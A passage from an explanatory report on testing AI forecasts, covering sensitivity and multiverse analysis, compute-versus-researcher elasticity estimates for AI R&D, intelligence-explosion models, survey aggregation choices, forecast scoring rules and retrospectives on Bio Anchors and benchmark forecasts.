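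Mixing different people's answers also broke the links between each person's answers, since someone who is hopeful about one step tends to be hopeful about the rest. When the economist kept each respondent's answers together, the arithmetic mean nearly doubled to about 17 percent, and the geometric mean was 2.3 percent. Missing answers may explain part of the increase, but its size is a good reason to keep each person's answers together, as Murray and colleagues did for their cyberattack model.

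Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, raises a related problem for models in which several layers of protection stand between humanity and catastrophe. Grossi argues that someone with no reason to favour any value for each layer will tend to underestimate the risk because of how the layers are related. Participants in a discussion reported in *A model based approach to AI existential risk* thought that Carlsmith's structure leans towards optimism, since humanity survives if any one of the steps fails, but they did not recommend simply replacing it with a structure in which everything has to go right. Varying the six numbers cannot answer either objection, because neither is about their values.

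### Shares of the variance

When a model has many inputs, an analyst can rank them by how much of the forecast's variance each one causes. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The usual measures are Sobol indices, after the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol. The first-order index of an input X, for an outcome Y, is

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

E[Y | X] is the average outcome when X has a given value and everything else varies. The numerator measures how much that average changes as X changes.

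With equal weights on the nine cases in the table, the mean is 20 months and the variance is 61.1. The average date is 12 months when D is 3, 20 when D is 5 and 28 when D is 7. The variance of those three averages is 42.7, so D accounts for 42.7/61.1 = 70 percent of the variance. The averages for the three values of H0 are 25, 20 and 15 months, with a variance of 16.7, so H0 accounts for 27 percent. The interaction between D and H0 accounts for the remaining 3 percent. The bell curves from the simulation give almost the same shares.

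Analysts often add a total index, which counts an input's own share and every interaction it takes part in. It is 73 percent for D and 30 percent for H0. If an input's total index is near zero, the modeller can fix it at any value in its range with little effect on the output, which is the most practical use of the method in a large model. A common scheme needs about 12,000 runs for ten inputs and 1,000 base draws. A spreadsheet can handle that easily, but a simulation that takes an hour per run would need about 12,000 hours of computing.

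The indices have two limitations. The shares add up to 100 percent only if the inputs are independent, and this agency's inputs aren't. They also measure contributions to variance, whether or not that variance affects the decision. H0 has the smaller share, 27 percent, but under the agency's original plan, which treated waiting as safe if the target was at least 18 months away, a present horizon of 20 hours would be enough by itself to change the choice. An analyst who fixed H0 because of its small share would have missed this.

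### Which inputs drive a compute-based timeline

The Direct Approach, a model published in 2023 by the research institute Epoch AI, forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. *Now THIS is forecasting*, published in 2024 by the forecasting group Convergence Analysis, explains the model and tests the effect of changing its inputs. Convergence Analysis could do this as an outsider because Epoch had put an interactive version of the model and its code online. Sarma and colleagues ask for this kind of open sensitivity analysis of every influential model.

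Epoch assumes that an AI system is as good at science as a scientist if nobody can tell its papers from a scientist's. A judge reads text until she is 90 percent sure who wrote it, and the longer she has to read, the better the system. Epoch calls the length at which the system counts as indistinguishable its k-performance threshold, here ψ, and sets it at roughly one scientific paper. Human judges use evidence less efficiently than a perfect reasoner would, so the model divides the length a human needs by a human slowdown factor φ to get the length a perfect judge needs. If φ is 10 and a human needs 250 pages, a perfect judge needs 25.

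The modellers then convert that length into the compute needed for training, using a scaling law, an observed relationship between a model's computing power and its errors. Epoch used the law that DeepMind published with its Chinchilla model in 2022. Finally, the modellers project when developers will be able to afford that much compute, given growing budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms. The result was a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50 percent by 2033 and 79 percent by 2100.

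The scaling law makes this model extremely sensitive to ψ and φ. Prediction error above the unavoidable minimum falls only slowly with compute, roughly as compute to the power −0.15 (from DeepMind's exponents of 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data). The reading length is inversely proportional to that error. So

compute required ∝ (ψ/φ)^6.5

A threshold ten times as long therefore needs about 3 million times as much compute. Convergence Analysis changed ψ and φ separately, but in the formula only their ratio counts. Taking the middle of each range of φ as the geometric mean of its ends, the results line up:

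| Change to the model | ψ/φ compared with the default | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| None (φ between 6.6 and 433) | 1 | 2033 |
| φ between 5 and 100 | 2.4 times | 2039 |
| ψ ten times as long | 10 times | 2057 |
| φ between 2 and 5 | 17 times | 2076 |

Nobody had measured φ when Epoch published the model, so the forecast dates depend heavily on a judgement about how well people spot machine-written text. Epoch's report describes an experiment that could measure φ, and running it would probably have improved the forecast more than better figures on chip prices.

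Changes in the other direction had little effect. The earliest median that Convergence Analysis could produce was 2025. This result comes from a rule in the model, which by default discards cases where training runs up to that time would already have sufficed, so it is not evidence that the forecast is stable. The interactive version also stalls when a user enters values far from Epoch's own, which limits how far outsiders can test the model.

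The scaling law turned out to be uncertain as well. In April 2024 Epoch's researchers reported that they could not reproduce DeepMind's fit from the published data, which they had to read off a graph. Convergence Analysis put both versions into Epoch's code:

| | DeepMind's fit | Epoch's new fit |
|---|---|---|
| Median date | 2054 | 2044 |
| Chance by 2030 | 10% | 19% |
| Chance by 2050 | 43% | 62% |
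| Median compute required (operations) | 10^36 | 10^34 |

In the first column, the code gives a median of 2054 and the interactive version gives 2033, although both use the same scaling law. Convergence Analysis suspects that the two use different values for φ and ψ and build the compute distribution differently. The 21-year gap is twice the effect of correcting the scaling law, and someone who quotes "the Direct Approach" without naming the version could be off by two decades.

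Cotra's Biological Anchors model also ends with affordable compute growing until it reaches a requirement, but that requirement is based on the brain instead of a test of indistinguishability. Convergence Analysis notes that critics find the analogy with the brain shaky.

The last step explains why the dates these models forecast can shift by decades when one estimate changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that affordable compute grows tenfold every 2 years while budgets are rising, and tenfold every 8 years once developers are spending all they can. If the requirement is a hundred times larger than expected, the date slips by 4 years in the first period and by 16 years in the second. The effect of an error in the brain estimate therefore depends on when spending levels off. An analyst who varied only the brain estimate and assumed that budgets keep rising would find only the 4-year delay.

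### Ranges that are too narrow

The results of all these methods depend on the input ranges that analysts choose. Suppose the agency's analysts had assumed that the doubling time, D, lay between 4.5 and 5.5 months. Their one-at-a-time tests on D would then put the target's arrival between months 18 and 22, always before month 24, and the decision to borrow inspectors would look safe. D's share of the variance would drop from 70 percent to 14 percent, but only because the analysts had assumed they knew D more precisely. The formula would be just as sensitive to D as before, so the smaller share would not show that the doubling time hardly matters.

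Real ranges are often too narrow in this way. Epoch calculated that DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 data points to justify the precision it reported for the scaling law, and it probably had about 400. In the productivity formula, Aghion and Bunel let the labour saving vary between 27 and 40 percent, the averages of a few early studies. Two later METR trials with software developers gave results outside that range. Developers took 19 percent more time with AI in the first trial, and those who returned for the second took 18 percent less. A saving of 18 percent would reduce the baseline gain from 0.68 points a year to about 0.31.

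Analysts can guard against choosing too narrow a range by starting from the break-even value instead. They first calculate that the agency's choice changes at a doubling time of 6 months. They then ask the experts what would have to happen for the horizon to double that slowly, and whether any evaluator, period or set of tasks has already produced a doubling time that long. METR's measurements for 2019 to 2025 gave about 7 months, so a range for D that stopped at 5.5 would have excluded the best-known measurement of the quantity.

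## Testing alternative definitions and model structures

The tests so far changed the numbers in the agency's formula but not the definition of what it forecasts. That definition counts a month of work as 160 hours and sets the required success rate at 50%, and other choices would be just as defensible. Analysts can assign probabilities to doubling times of 4, 5 and 7 months because they are uncertain how fast the horizon will double. They can't assign a probability to the 160-hour month because it is a definition, so they run the forecast once for each alternative and report the results side by side.

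### Four versions of the agency's milestone

Suppose that one official wants the systems to succeed in 80 percent of attempts, and another wants a target of 2,000 hours, about a working year. If METR's success curve has a slope of 1, the present horizon of 10 hours at 50 percent success is 2.5 hours at 80 percent. The four combinations give:

| Success rate | Target | Doublings needed | Months if D = 5 | Months if D is 3 to 7 | D at which the target is 24 months away |
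|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 160 hours | 4 | 20 | 12–28 | 6.0 |
| 80% | 160 hours | 6 | 30 | 18–42 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 2,000 hours | 7.6 | 38 | 23–54 | 3.1 |
| 80% | 2,000 hours | 9.6 | 48 | 29–68 | 2.5 |

Officials who agree on how fast AI is improving would still predict dates between 20 and 48 months away, depending on which definition they use. If the doubling time (D) also varies, the range widens to between 12 and 68 months. The agency's ordinary procedure takes 24 months. When D is 5, only the first definition puts the milestone within that time, so an official using any of the other three would see no reason to pay for borrowed inspectors. When D is 3, three of the four definitions would justify the expense, and when D is 7, none would.

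The average of the four dates is month 34, but none of the milestones is due then, so an agency that planned for that month would be wrong about all four.

The table also contains ordinary uncertainty about inputs. The 80 percent horizon of 2.5 hours depends on the slope, which data can settle. The results of Claude Opus 4.6 implied a slope nearer 0.6, which would shorten that horizon to about 1 hour and move the second date from 30 months to 37. The table also uses the same doubling time for both success rates, which matches what METR's researchers found, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026).

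The choice of definition depends on what the agency is worried about. A criminal who can see at once whether a break-in worked may accept a system that fails half the time, but a company that lets AI keep its accounts unsupervised needs one that rarely fails. The agency's inspectors visit companies, and its question requires that no employee corrected the system's work, which favors the definition with the higher success rate. The head of inspections has to choose the definition, and the register should list the others with their dates.

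### Running every combination

The table is a small multiverse analysis, a method in which analysts list the defensible choices, run the calculation for every combination, and report all the results. Psychologists and statisticians developed it in the 2010s because small, unreported choices could lead analysts to opposite results from the same data. A conclusion is robust if it holds across the reasonable combinations.

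A specification curve makes a large set of results easier to read. The analyst sorts the results from lowest to highest, plots them, and marks under each one the options that produced it. The reader can then see whether a single choice separates the high results from the low ones. In the agency's case, the two earliest dates both use the 160-hour target, so the target matters more than the success rate.

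Adding a third choice, such as whether growth stays exponential or speeds up, would double the table to eight rows. Ten choices with two options each would make 1,024 combinations, and analysts with slow models may have to run a random sample of them. Unlike in a Monte Carlo simulation, nobody has assigned probabilities to the definitions, so if 30 percent of the combinations give a date before 2029, that does not mean the date has a 30 percent chance of falling before 2029.

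### Compute and researchers in AI development

A laboratory improves its algorithms with ideas and with experiments that test them. If AI systems learn to do the thinking, a laboratory could soon have the equivalent of a hundred times as many researchers, but it would still have the same chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how far extra researchers can make up for missing compute. They used this model:

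improvement in algorithms = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

F(K, L) = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

A is the present quality of the algorithms, K is the compute for research and L is the labour, human or artificial. The exponent φ describes whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find, λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, γ is the weight of compute, and θ is a constant. F combines compute and labour into research effort. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits how much the plentiful one can contribute.

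Suppose that compute and labour have equal weight, compute stays fixed, and the number of researchers grows a hundredfold. Research effort then grows as follows:

| Elasticity σ | Effort with 100 times the researchers | Effort with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | unlimited |
| 1 | 10 times | unlimited |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

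Whitfill and Wu then ask under what conditions algorithms would improve explosively without new chips once AI can fully replace human researchers. If σ is above 1, this happens when φ + λ is greater than 1, which earlier researchers considered possible. If σ is below 1, it happens only when φ alone is greater than 1. Discoveries would then have to make later ones so much easier that a fixed team of humans could have set off the explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

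However, software progress could speed up substantially without an explosion. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, unlimited AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30 times if ρ is −0.2 (the 0.83 row of the table). "Compute and labour are complements" is therefore too vague to use as an input, since it covers both a thirtyfold acceleration and no acceleration.

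No laboratory has tried doubling its researchers to see what happens, so Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how laboratories responded to prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to salaries, a laboratory buys more compute per employee, and σ measures how much more:

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(wage/price of compute)

With σ at 2.58, halving the relative price of compute leads to about six times as much compute per employee. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The regressions have 27 firm-year observations, although the periods that Whitfill and Wu list add up to 25. Staff numbers come from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips.

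They defined compute, K, in two ways. The first is the raw amount of research compute. The second is research compute divided by training compute, which represents the number of experiments a laboratory can run near the size of its largest models. If a laboratory gets ten times the chips but also trains models ten times as large, K rises a lot under the first definition and stays the same under the second. With the second definition, they also added training compute to the regression.

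The first definition gave an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58 and the second gave −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the second estimate has a standard error of 0.18, so it is compatible with zero, which would mean perfect complements. Under the first definition, adding many AI researchers could speed up AI research without more chips, whereas under the second they would have to wait to run the same few large experiments.

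The two answers differ because the prices of raw compute and frontier-scale experiments moved in opposite directions relative to salaries. Raw compute became much cheaper, and laboratories shifted their spending towards it, as they would if it could replace researchers. Frontier-scale experiments became more expensive because the models grew so fast, but laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on them, as they would if researchers could not work without them.

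### A twelve-result specification curve

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with other data and methods, which makes their work a small multiverse analysis:

| Version of the analysis | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
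| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wage levels used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The six results for frontier-scale experiments are all lower than the six for raw compute. The definition of the compute input matters more than any choice of years, firms or prices.

Whitfill and Wu describe the raw-compute results as showing substitutes in every check. However, the 0.89 estimate is below 1, which indicates complements, though only by about one standard error. The estimate of 1.49 for the years since 2020 has a standard error of 0.67, so it does not rule out complements either. Two of the five checks therefore leave open whether the inputs are substitutes or complements, which matters to anyone using 2.58 as an input.

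The weakest input is research compute, which the laboratories do not publish. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was one third of training compute for every firm in every year, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024. If the true ratio were different but constant, the estimate of σ would not change, because the regression's constant would absorb the error. A ratio that changed over time could bias the estimate. If compute became ten times cheaper relative to labour while the ratio of research to training compute tripled, the raw-compute estimate of 2.58 should have been about 3.1. If the ratio instead fell by two thirds, the estimate should have been about 2.1, which is still well above 1.

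The assumption is a bigger problem for the frontier estimate, which concerns the number of large experiments, defined as research compute divided by training compute. The assumption fixes that number at one third in every row of the data. Once the regression also holds training compute constant, wages and prices can explain only variation in the number of employees. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The −0.10 is therefore poor evidence that researchers and experiments are complements, though they may well be.

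Denain and Wu (2026) have since published better figures for the ratio in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They estimated the share of research and development compute budgets that three companies spent on the final training of released models. The share was 9.6 percent at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they went public. For every dollar of final training, OpenAI spent about nine dollars on other development work and MiniMax about three and a half, compared with the assumed 33 cents.

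The news report and Denain and Wu probably draw the line between research and training in different places, which explains part of the gap. Their figures also measure spending, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final training runs do. Most importantly, the figures cover about one year for each company, so they can't show whether the ratio changed between 2014 and 2024, which would distort σ.

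### Later work on the same question

Whitfill and Wu co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls their 2025 findings inconclusive. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, reached a similar view in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They conclude from limited data that software alone cannot set off an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow this way. Small experiments may reveal little about the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones.

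Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, examined the case between the two estimates, in which σ is exactly 1. They gave compute about two thirds of the weight, which cuts the returns to research (the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles) to about a third. Progress accelerates by itself only if returns are above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from the same work when labour is the only input. Dividing these by three gives 0.4 to 0.6, so even this moderate change of structure reverses the conclusion.

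To avoid choosing a value for σ, Cunningham and colleagues ask how much research speeds up today when AI systems get slightly better, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results. In their formula, progress accelerates by itself if the product of three factors exceeds 1: the returns to research, the gain in research effort per unit of capability, and the gain in capability from better algorithms. They estimate the first at 1 and the third at 6.5, so the second must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point on the index. Anthropic staff have reported that AI makes them about 4 times as productive. Spread over the 16 points gained since early 2025, that is 9 percent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. On these numbers, AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself.

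But the returns to research depend on how one defines algorithmic progress, and Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates. Putting each of them into the same formula gives different thresholds:

| What the estimate of progress covers | Efficiency gain per year | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, at small scale | 1.5 times | 42% |
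| Pretraining at frontier scale | 2.5 times | 18% |
| Pretraining to a fixed level of performance (their choice) | 3 times | 15% |
| All stages of development, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 13% |
| All stages of development, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 7% |

The present 9 percent is above the last threshold and below the other four, so whether it falls below the threshold depends on the definition of progress. Exceeding the last threshold does not show that an explosion has begun. That row combines a recent estimate of progress with an older assumption that research effort triples every year, and effort has probably grown faster since AI agents began doing part of the work.

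The elasticity σ also falls as bottlenecks appear, so a measurement from today cannot establish what will happen when AI does most of the work. The forecast still depends on σ, even if the estimate for the present avoids it.

Tadepalli used a different model structure, in which research consists of many tasks that AI gradually takes over. Progress accelerates by itself only if AI systems become cheaper to run fast enough and learn new tasks fast enough. Both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 random draws, but Tadepalli warns against reading this share as a probability. The elasticity between tasks, which ranged from 0 to 0.83, accounted for only 2 percent of the uncertainty.

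That small share holds within this model. The elasticity range leaves out the case of substitutes, but adding it would change little, since the first condition alone held in 56 percent of draws and the share can't exceed that. A more serious omission is compute for experiments, which Tadepalli acknowledges is not in the model, so no value of the elasticity could represent the queue for large experiments.

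The most influential input, the speed at which AI becomes cheaper to run, mixes definitions. Tadepalli gave half the weight to an estimate from the prices of running AI models and a sixth each to three others, then divided the average by the growth of research staff. The result is a return of 1.07, just above the required 1. The four measures taken separately give:

| Measure of efficiency progress | Return |
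|---|---|
| Compute for running a model at a fixed score | 1.36 |
| Compute for pretraining to fixed performance | 1.15 |
| Compute for training image classifiers | 1.07 |
| Only gains that do not depend on larger scale | 0.10 |

Tadepalli defends averaging the four measures because each is an imperfect measure of the right quantity. That is a fair reason to average the first three, which are close together. The fourth estimates how much algorithms would have improved if models had never grown, which is a different quantity. Leaving it out raises the average return from 1.07 to about 1.26. A reader who saw only 1.07 would think that the evidence was close to the threshold, when three measures are above it and one is far below.

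In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) varies the growth equation itself. Modellers often assume that capability A grows at a rate proportional to A^r, which reaches infinity at a definite date if r is above 1. Ord points out that growth at a rate proportional to A × log(A) is also faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. If both curves start at A = 10 with an initial growth rate of 100 percent a year, the first, with r = 1.1, grows a thousandfold in about 5 years and becomes infinite in year 10. The logarithmic form grows a thousandfold in only 3.2 years. Ord notes that modellers do not expect real systems to reach infinity, so when a given gain arrives matters more to a planner than whether the curve has a singularity.

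### One survey, several headline dates

Choices of this kind also affect forecasts that people simply report. The 2023 AI Impacts survey, with its dates of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, is an example. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, analysed the same answers with other methods:

| Analysis | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
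| Tasks, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, original method (recalculated) | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski changed the fitted curves, the averaging rule and the treatment of the two questions. The organisers had fitted a gamma distribution, a curve with two adjustable parameters, which usually cannot match all three of a person's answers. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. Curves that pass through all three points fit each person better, but they barely change the combined result because most of the original fits were acceptable. Someone short of time could leave the choice of curve out of the grid.

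The averaging rule strongly affects the combined forecast. The organisers took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski took the median. If five people give probabilities of 0, 0, 5, 40 and 90 percent by 2040, the mean is 27 percent and the median is 5 percent. If they give 10, 90, 100, 100 and 100 percent by 2100, the mean is 80 percent and the median is 100 percent. The median thus gives lower probabilities for early years and higher ones for late years, which makes the combined curve steeper. Adamczewski's 20 and 80 percent points are 55 years apart, compared with 79 for tasks under the original method.

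Adamczewski rates the numerical effect of using the median as high but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement, so a careful report would show results both with and without it. He prefers the median partly for convenience, because taking it across years or across probabilities gives the same curve.

Combining the two questions conflicts with the advice to keep definitions apart. Adamczewski argues that the tasks and occupations questions ask about the same event in two ways, so the gap between their forecast dates reflects the wording. He also thinks that readers will remember one number whatever the organisers do. Of 20 articles citing the survey, six gave only the tasks date, one gave both that and the later occupations date, and 13 gave neither.

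The argument holds when two definitions describe the same event. The agency's four definitions describe different events, since a system could do half of all 160-hour projects years before it could do 80 percent of 2,000-hour ones. For the survey, the combined estimate of 2073 is a better headline than 2047 alone, but it hides the gap between the answers to the two questions. Printing all three rows would show that gap and take little more space. Adamczewski also published the code with adjustable settings, so anyone who disagrees with a choice can test another.

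### Which alternatives belong in the comparison

To decide whether an alternative is reasonable, an analyst can ask whether a well-informed opponent would defend it after seeing how it works. Averaging the survey respondents' years instead of their probabilities fails this test. Among people asked directly for the year with a 50 percent chance of full automation of labor, the median answer was 70 years away, but the mean was about 784,000 years away because a few people gave enormous numbers. Including the mean for completeness would add a meaningless row to the results.

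Data can rule out other choices. METR compared its curve shapes by how well each predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. Whitfill and Wu also use data to argue against their own raw-compute version. If it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed σ, but σ changed from 2.58 to −0.10. However, they calculate research compute as training compute divided by three, so adding training compute could change the estimate even if the raw-compute version were right, which weakens their argument.

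Analysts should finalize the list of alternatives before they see any results, as with the ranges in the register. They should also ask someone who expects a different answer to add to it.

Critics of multiverse analysis object that a large grid can hide a good specification among poor ones. Five of Whitfill and Wu's twelve estimates are above 1, which implies substitutes, but this does not mean that the probability of substitutes is 42 percent. If they had tried ten more sources of wage data with raw compute and found substitutes each time, the share would have risen to 15 of 22, or 68 percent, with no new evidence on which definition of compute is right. A careless analyst can also make an inconvenient result look like an outlier by adding weak variants.

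The objection is a good reason not to count results. Analysts can instead group results by the choice that makes them differ, say which version they consider best and why, and then look for evidence on that choice. For compute and labour, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of each, which would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

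Doubling the number of researchers may be too small a change to ask managers about. With equal weights, it would raise research effort by 47 percent if σ is 2.58 and by 40 percent if σ is 0.83, and few managers could judge that difference. With ten times the researchers, effort would be 4.6 times as high if σ is 2.58, 2.8 times as high if it is 0.83, and unchanged if it is 0.

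## Comparing variables with what happened

The agency's analysts have varied the numbers, definitions and structure of their forecast, but none of those tests compares it with actual events. They can make that comparison by running the model on past data they did not use to fit it, or by publishing a forecast and scoring it when the question resolves.

### Testing on past data

To test a model on the past, an analyst picks a cut-off date, fits the model to what people knew by then, and compares its predictions with what came next. Suppose the evaluator measured a time horizon of 1.25 hours on 1 July 2025, and earlier measurements gave a doubling time of 7 months. The formula predicts 1.25 × 2^(12/7) = 4.1 hours for 1 July 2026. If the evaluator measured 5 hours on that date, the time horizon would have doubled twice in 12 months, giving a doubling time of 6 months.

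The result is mild evidence against simply extending the old trend. It can't refute the panel's 5-month estimate, because the panel judged that the next two years will be faster than the past. But it shows that the panel expects faster progress than in the latest year.

Later information easily leaks into such a test. The evaluator first reported 6 hours and then corrected the figure to 5. With the uncorrected figure, the doubling time for the year would have been 5.3 months and the old trend would have looked worse. Analysts should start from the July 2025 figure as it stood in July 2025, because a forecaster at the time could not have used later corrections. Hindsight also affects the choice of formula. If someone picks an accelerating curve in 2026 because the chart bends upward, showing that the curve reproduces the bend does not test it. The problem is worse when the forecaster is a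 language model, because its training text may contain the outcome.

There is also little past data to test on. METR's measurements run from 2019 to May 2026, which covers only about four separate 20-month periods, and there is no data before the first one to fit.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual score for a yes-or-no event is the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome that also sets the penalties in the LEAP panel's prizes. Suppose an event occurs after one forecaster gave it a probability of 0.2 and another gave it 0.6:

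(1 − 0.2)² = 0.64

(1 − 0.6)² = 0.16

A lower score is better, so the second forecaster did better here, but that doesn't make her the better forecaster. If two out of ten such events occur, the one who always says 0.2 averages 0.16 and the one who always says 0.6 averages 0.32.

A Brier score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. Metaculus found a score of 0.207 on its yes-or-no questions about AI and disputed a claim that this was close to chance. Whether it is depends on what share of the events happened. If half did, 0.207 is better than anyone could score by giving the same probability every time. If only 29 percent did, someone who answered 29 percent to every question would have scored about the same.

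The Brier score also barely separates forecasts of rare events. If an accident doesn't happen, a forecast of 1 percent scores 0.0001 and one of 0.1 percent scores 0.000001. If it does happen, they score 0.980 and 0.998. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, would then be 4.6 and 6.9. It penalizes misplaced confidence much more heavily, and the penalty is infinite if an event happens after a forecast of zero. But no score can tell us much about forecasts of a catastrophe that hasn't happened or that would leave nobody alive to score them.

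For a quantity such as a date, forecasters often use the continuous ranked probability score. At each possible date, it takes the forecast probability that the event has happened by then, subtracts 1 if it has and 0 if it hasn't, and squares the difference. It then adds up the squares along the whole timeline, so a lower score is better. Suppose the agency's target arrives after 12 months. A forecast of exactly 20 months scores 8, the size of the error. A forecast that gives equal chances to 12, 20 and 28 months scores (2/3)² × 8 + (1/3)² × 8 = 4.4. Both centre on month 20, but the second scores better because it allowed for D being 3.

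### Finding the input that was wrong

A score measures the size of the agency's error but not its cause. Suppose systems reach a horizon of 160 hours after 12 months, when the agency had forecast 20 months. There are two simple explanations. The doubling time may have been 3 months instead of 5, or the best systems may already have been at about 30 hours when the register listed 10, so that reaching 160 took only 12/5 = 2.4 doublings.

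The explanations lead to different forecasts for the next target. Going from 160 to 2,000 hours takes 3.6 doublings, which is 11 months if D is 3 and 18 months if it is 5. To choose between the explanations, an agency needs to have recorded H0 and D, not just "20 months", so that it can compare both with later measurements. After 5 months, the horizon would be about 32 hours under the first explanation and 61 hours under the second.

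Ajeya Cotra published the inputs to her Biological Anchors model, so others have been able to compare them with what happened. The 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* examines why a model whose premises held up so well gave a median around 2050, which now looks about twenty years late. It draws on John Crox's comparison of the assumptions in Cotra's and Tom Davidson's models with data from Epoch AI. The important quantity is effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The first figure in the table below follows from the other two in its column.

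| Growth per year | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute for the largest training runs | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Effective compute takes about 22 years to grow a trillionfold at 3.6 times a year, and about 12 years at 10.7 times. Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computing were close, and about three quarters of the gap between the two growth rates (measured in logarithms) comes from algorithms. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of the model. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement per year. She adjusted that rate downward, but even the unadjusted figure would have left most of the error, because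 progress on an old, fairly easy task was a poor guide to progress at the frontier.

*Takeoff speeds update crunch time* reran Davidson's model with newer inputs. The original put full automation of the economy around 2040. Faster growth in effective compute moved that date to late 2034, and, separately, a higher estimate of how much AI research current systems could already automate moved it to 2032. Together, the two changes moved it to late 2028.

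Only the growth figures come from comparing an input with what happened. The rerun uses 2.5 percent as the share of AI research tasks that 2024 systems could automate, a value chosen from a range of 1 to 10 percent that is described there as hard to ground empirically. That judgement cut the compute required for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 operations, so the larger of the two separate shifts came from replacing one estimate with another.

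*Contra Alexander's half-defence of Bio Anchors* also objects to the kinder verdict on Cotra, arguing that the compute AGI requires was the hard part of the problem and that she got it badly wrong. Nobody can check that input until AGI exists. Astral Codex Ten had already argued that the extreme anchors cancel out, so that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result, but this shows only that the average is stable. A reader commenting on the Astral Codex Ten post suspects that social pressure shaped reports of this kind, but admits that this is hard to test. If so, correcting one input in hindsight would make the model look better than it was, because a modeller who had started with the right growth rate might have adjusted something else to keep the forecast date respectable.

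### Benchmark forecasts since 2021

The oldest careful record of this kind began in August 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks each June until 2025. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports the first results. On MATH, a set of competition problems, forecasters expected a best score of 12.7 percent, and the actual best was 50.3 percent. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57.1 percent, and the actual best was about 68 percent. Both results lay in the far tails of the forecast distributions. Progress was slower than forecast on recognising images altered to fool the system.

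The miss was partly due to the platform's cap on how wide a range people could enter, and partly to timing. The 50.3 percent result came out on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7 percent, so the forecast would have been slightly too high if the question had closed a day earlier. The result also surprised a separate group that Steinhardt had commissioned to forecast without the cap, since 50.3 percent was around the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

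He then registered his own forecasts for June 2023. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that MATH reached 69.6 percent, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and MMLU 86.4 percent, at the 66th. That is a good result, though on only two questions. More unusually, he had written down where he expected the gains on MATH to come from, and he scored those expectations as well:

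| Source of improvement on MATH | Expected gain if it happened | His later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways of choosing among many answers | 8 points, up to 25 | 0 |
| More mathematical training data at the final stage | about 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3–5, up to 10 | 8 |
| Better balance of model size and data | 4 | 4 |
| Larger model | about 2 | 5 |
| More general training data | not considered | 2 |

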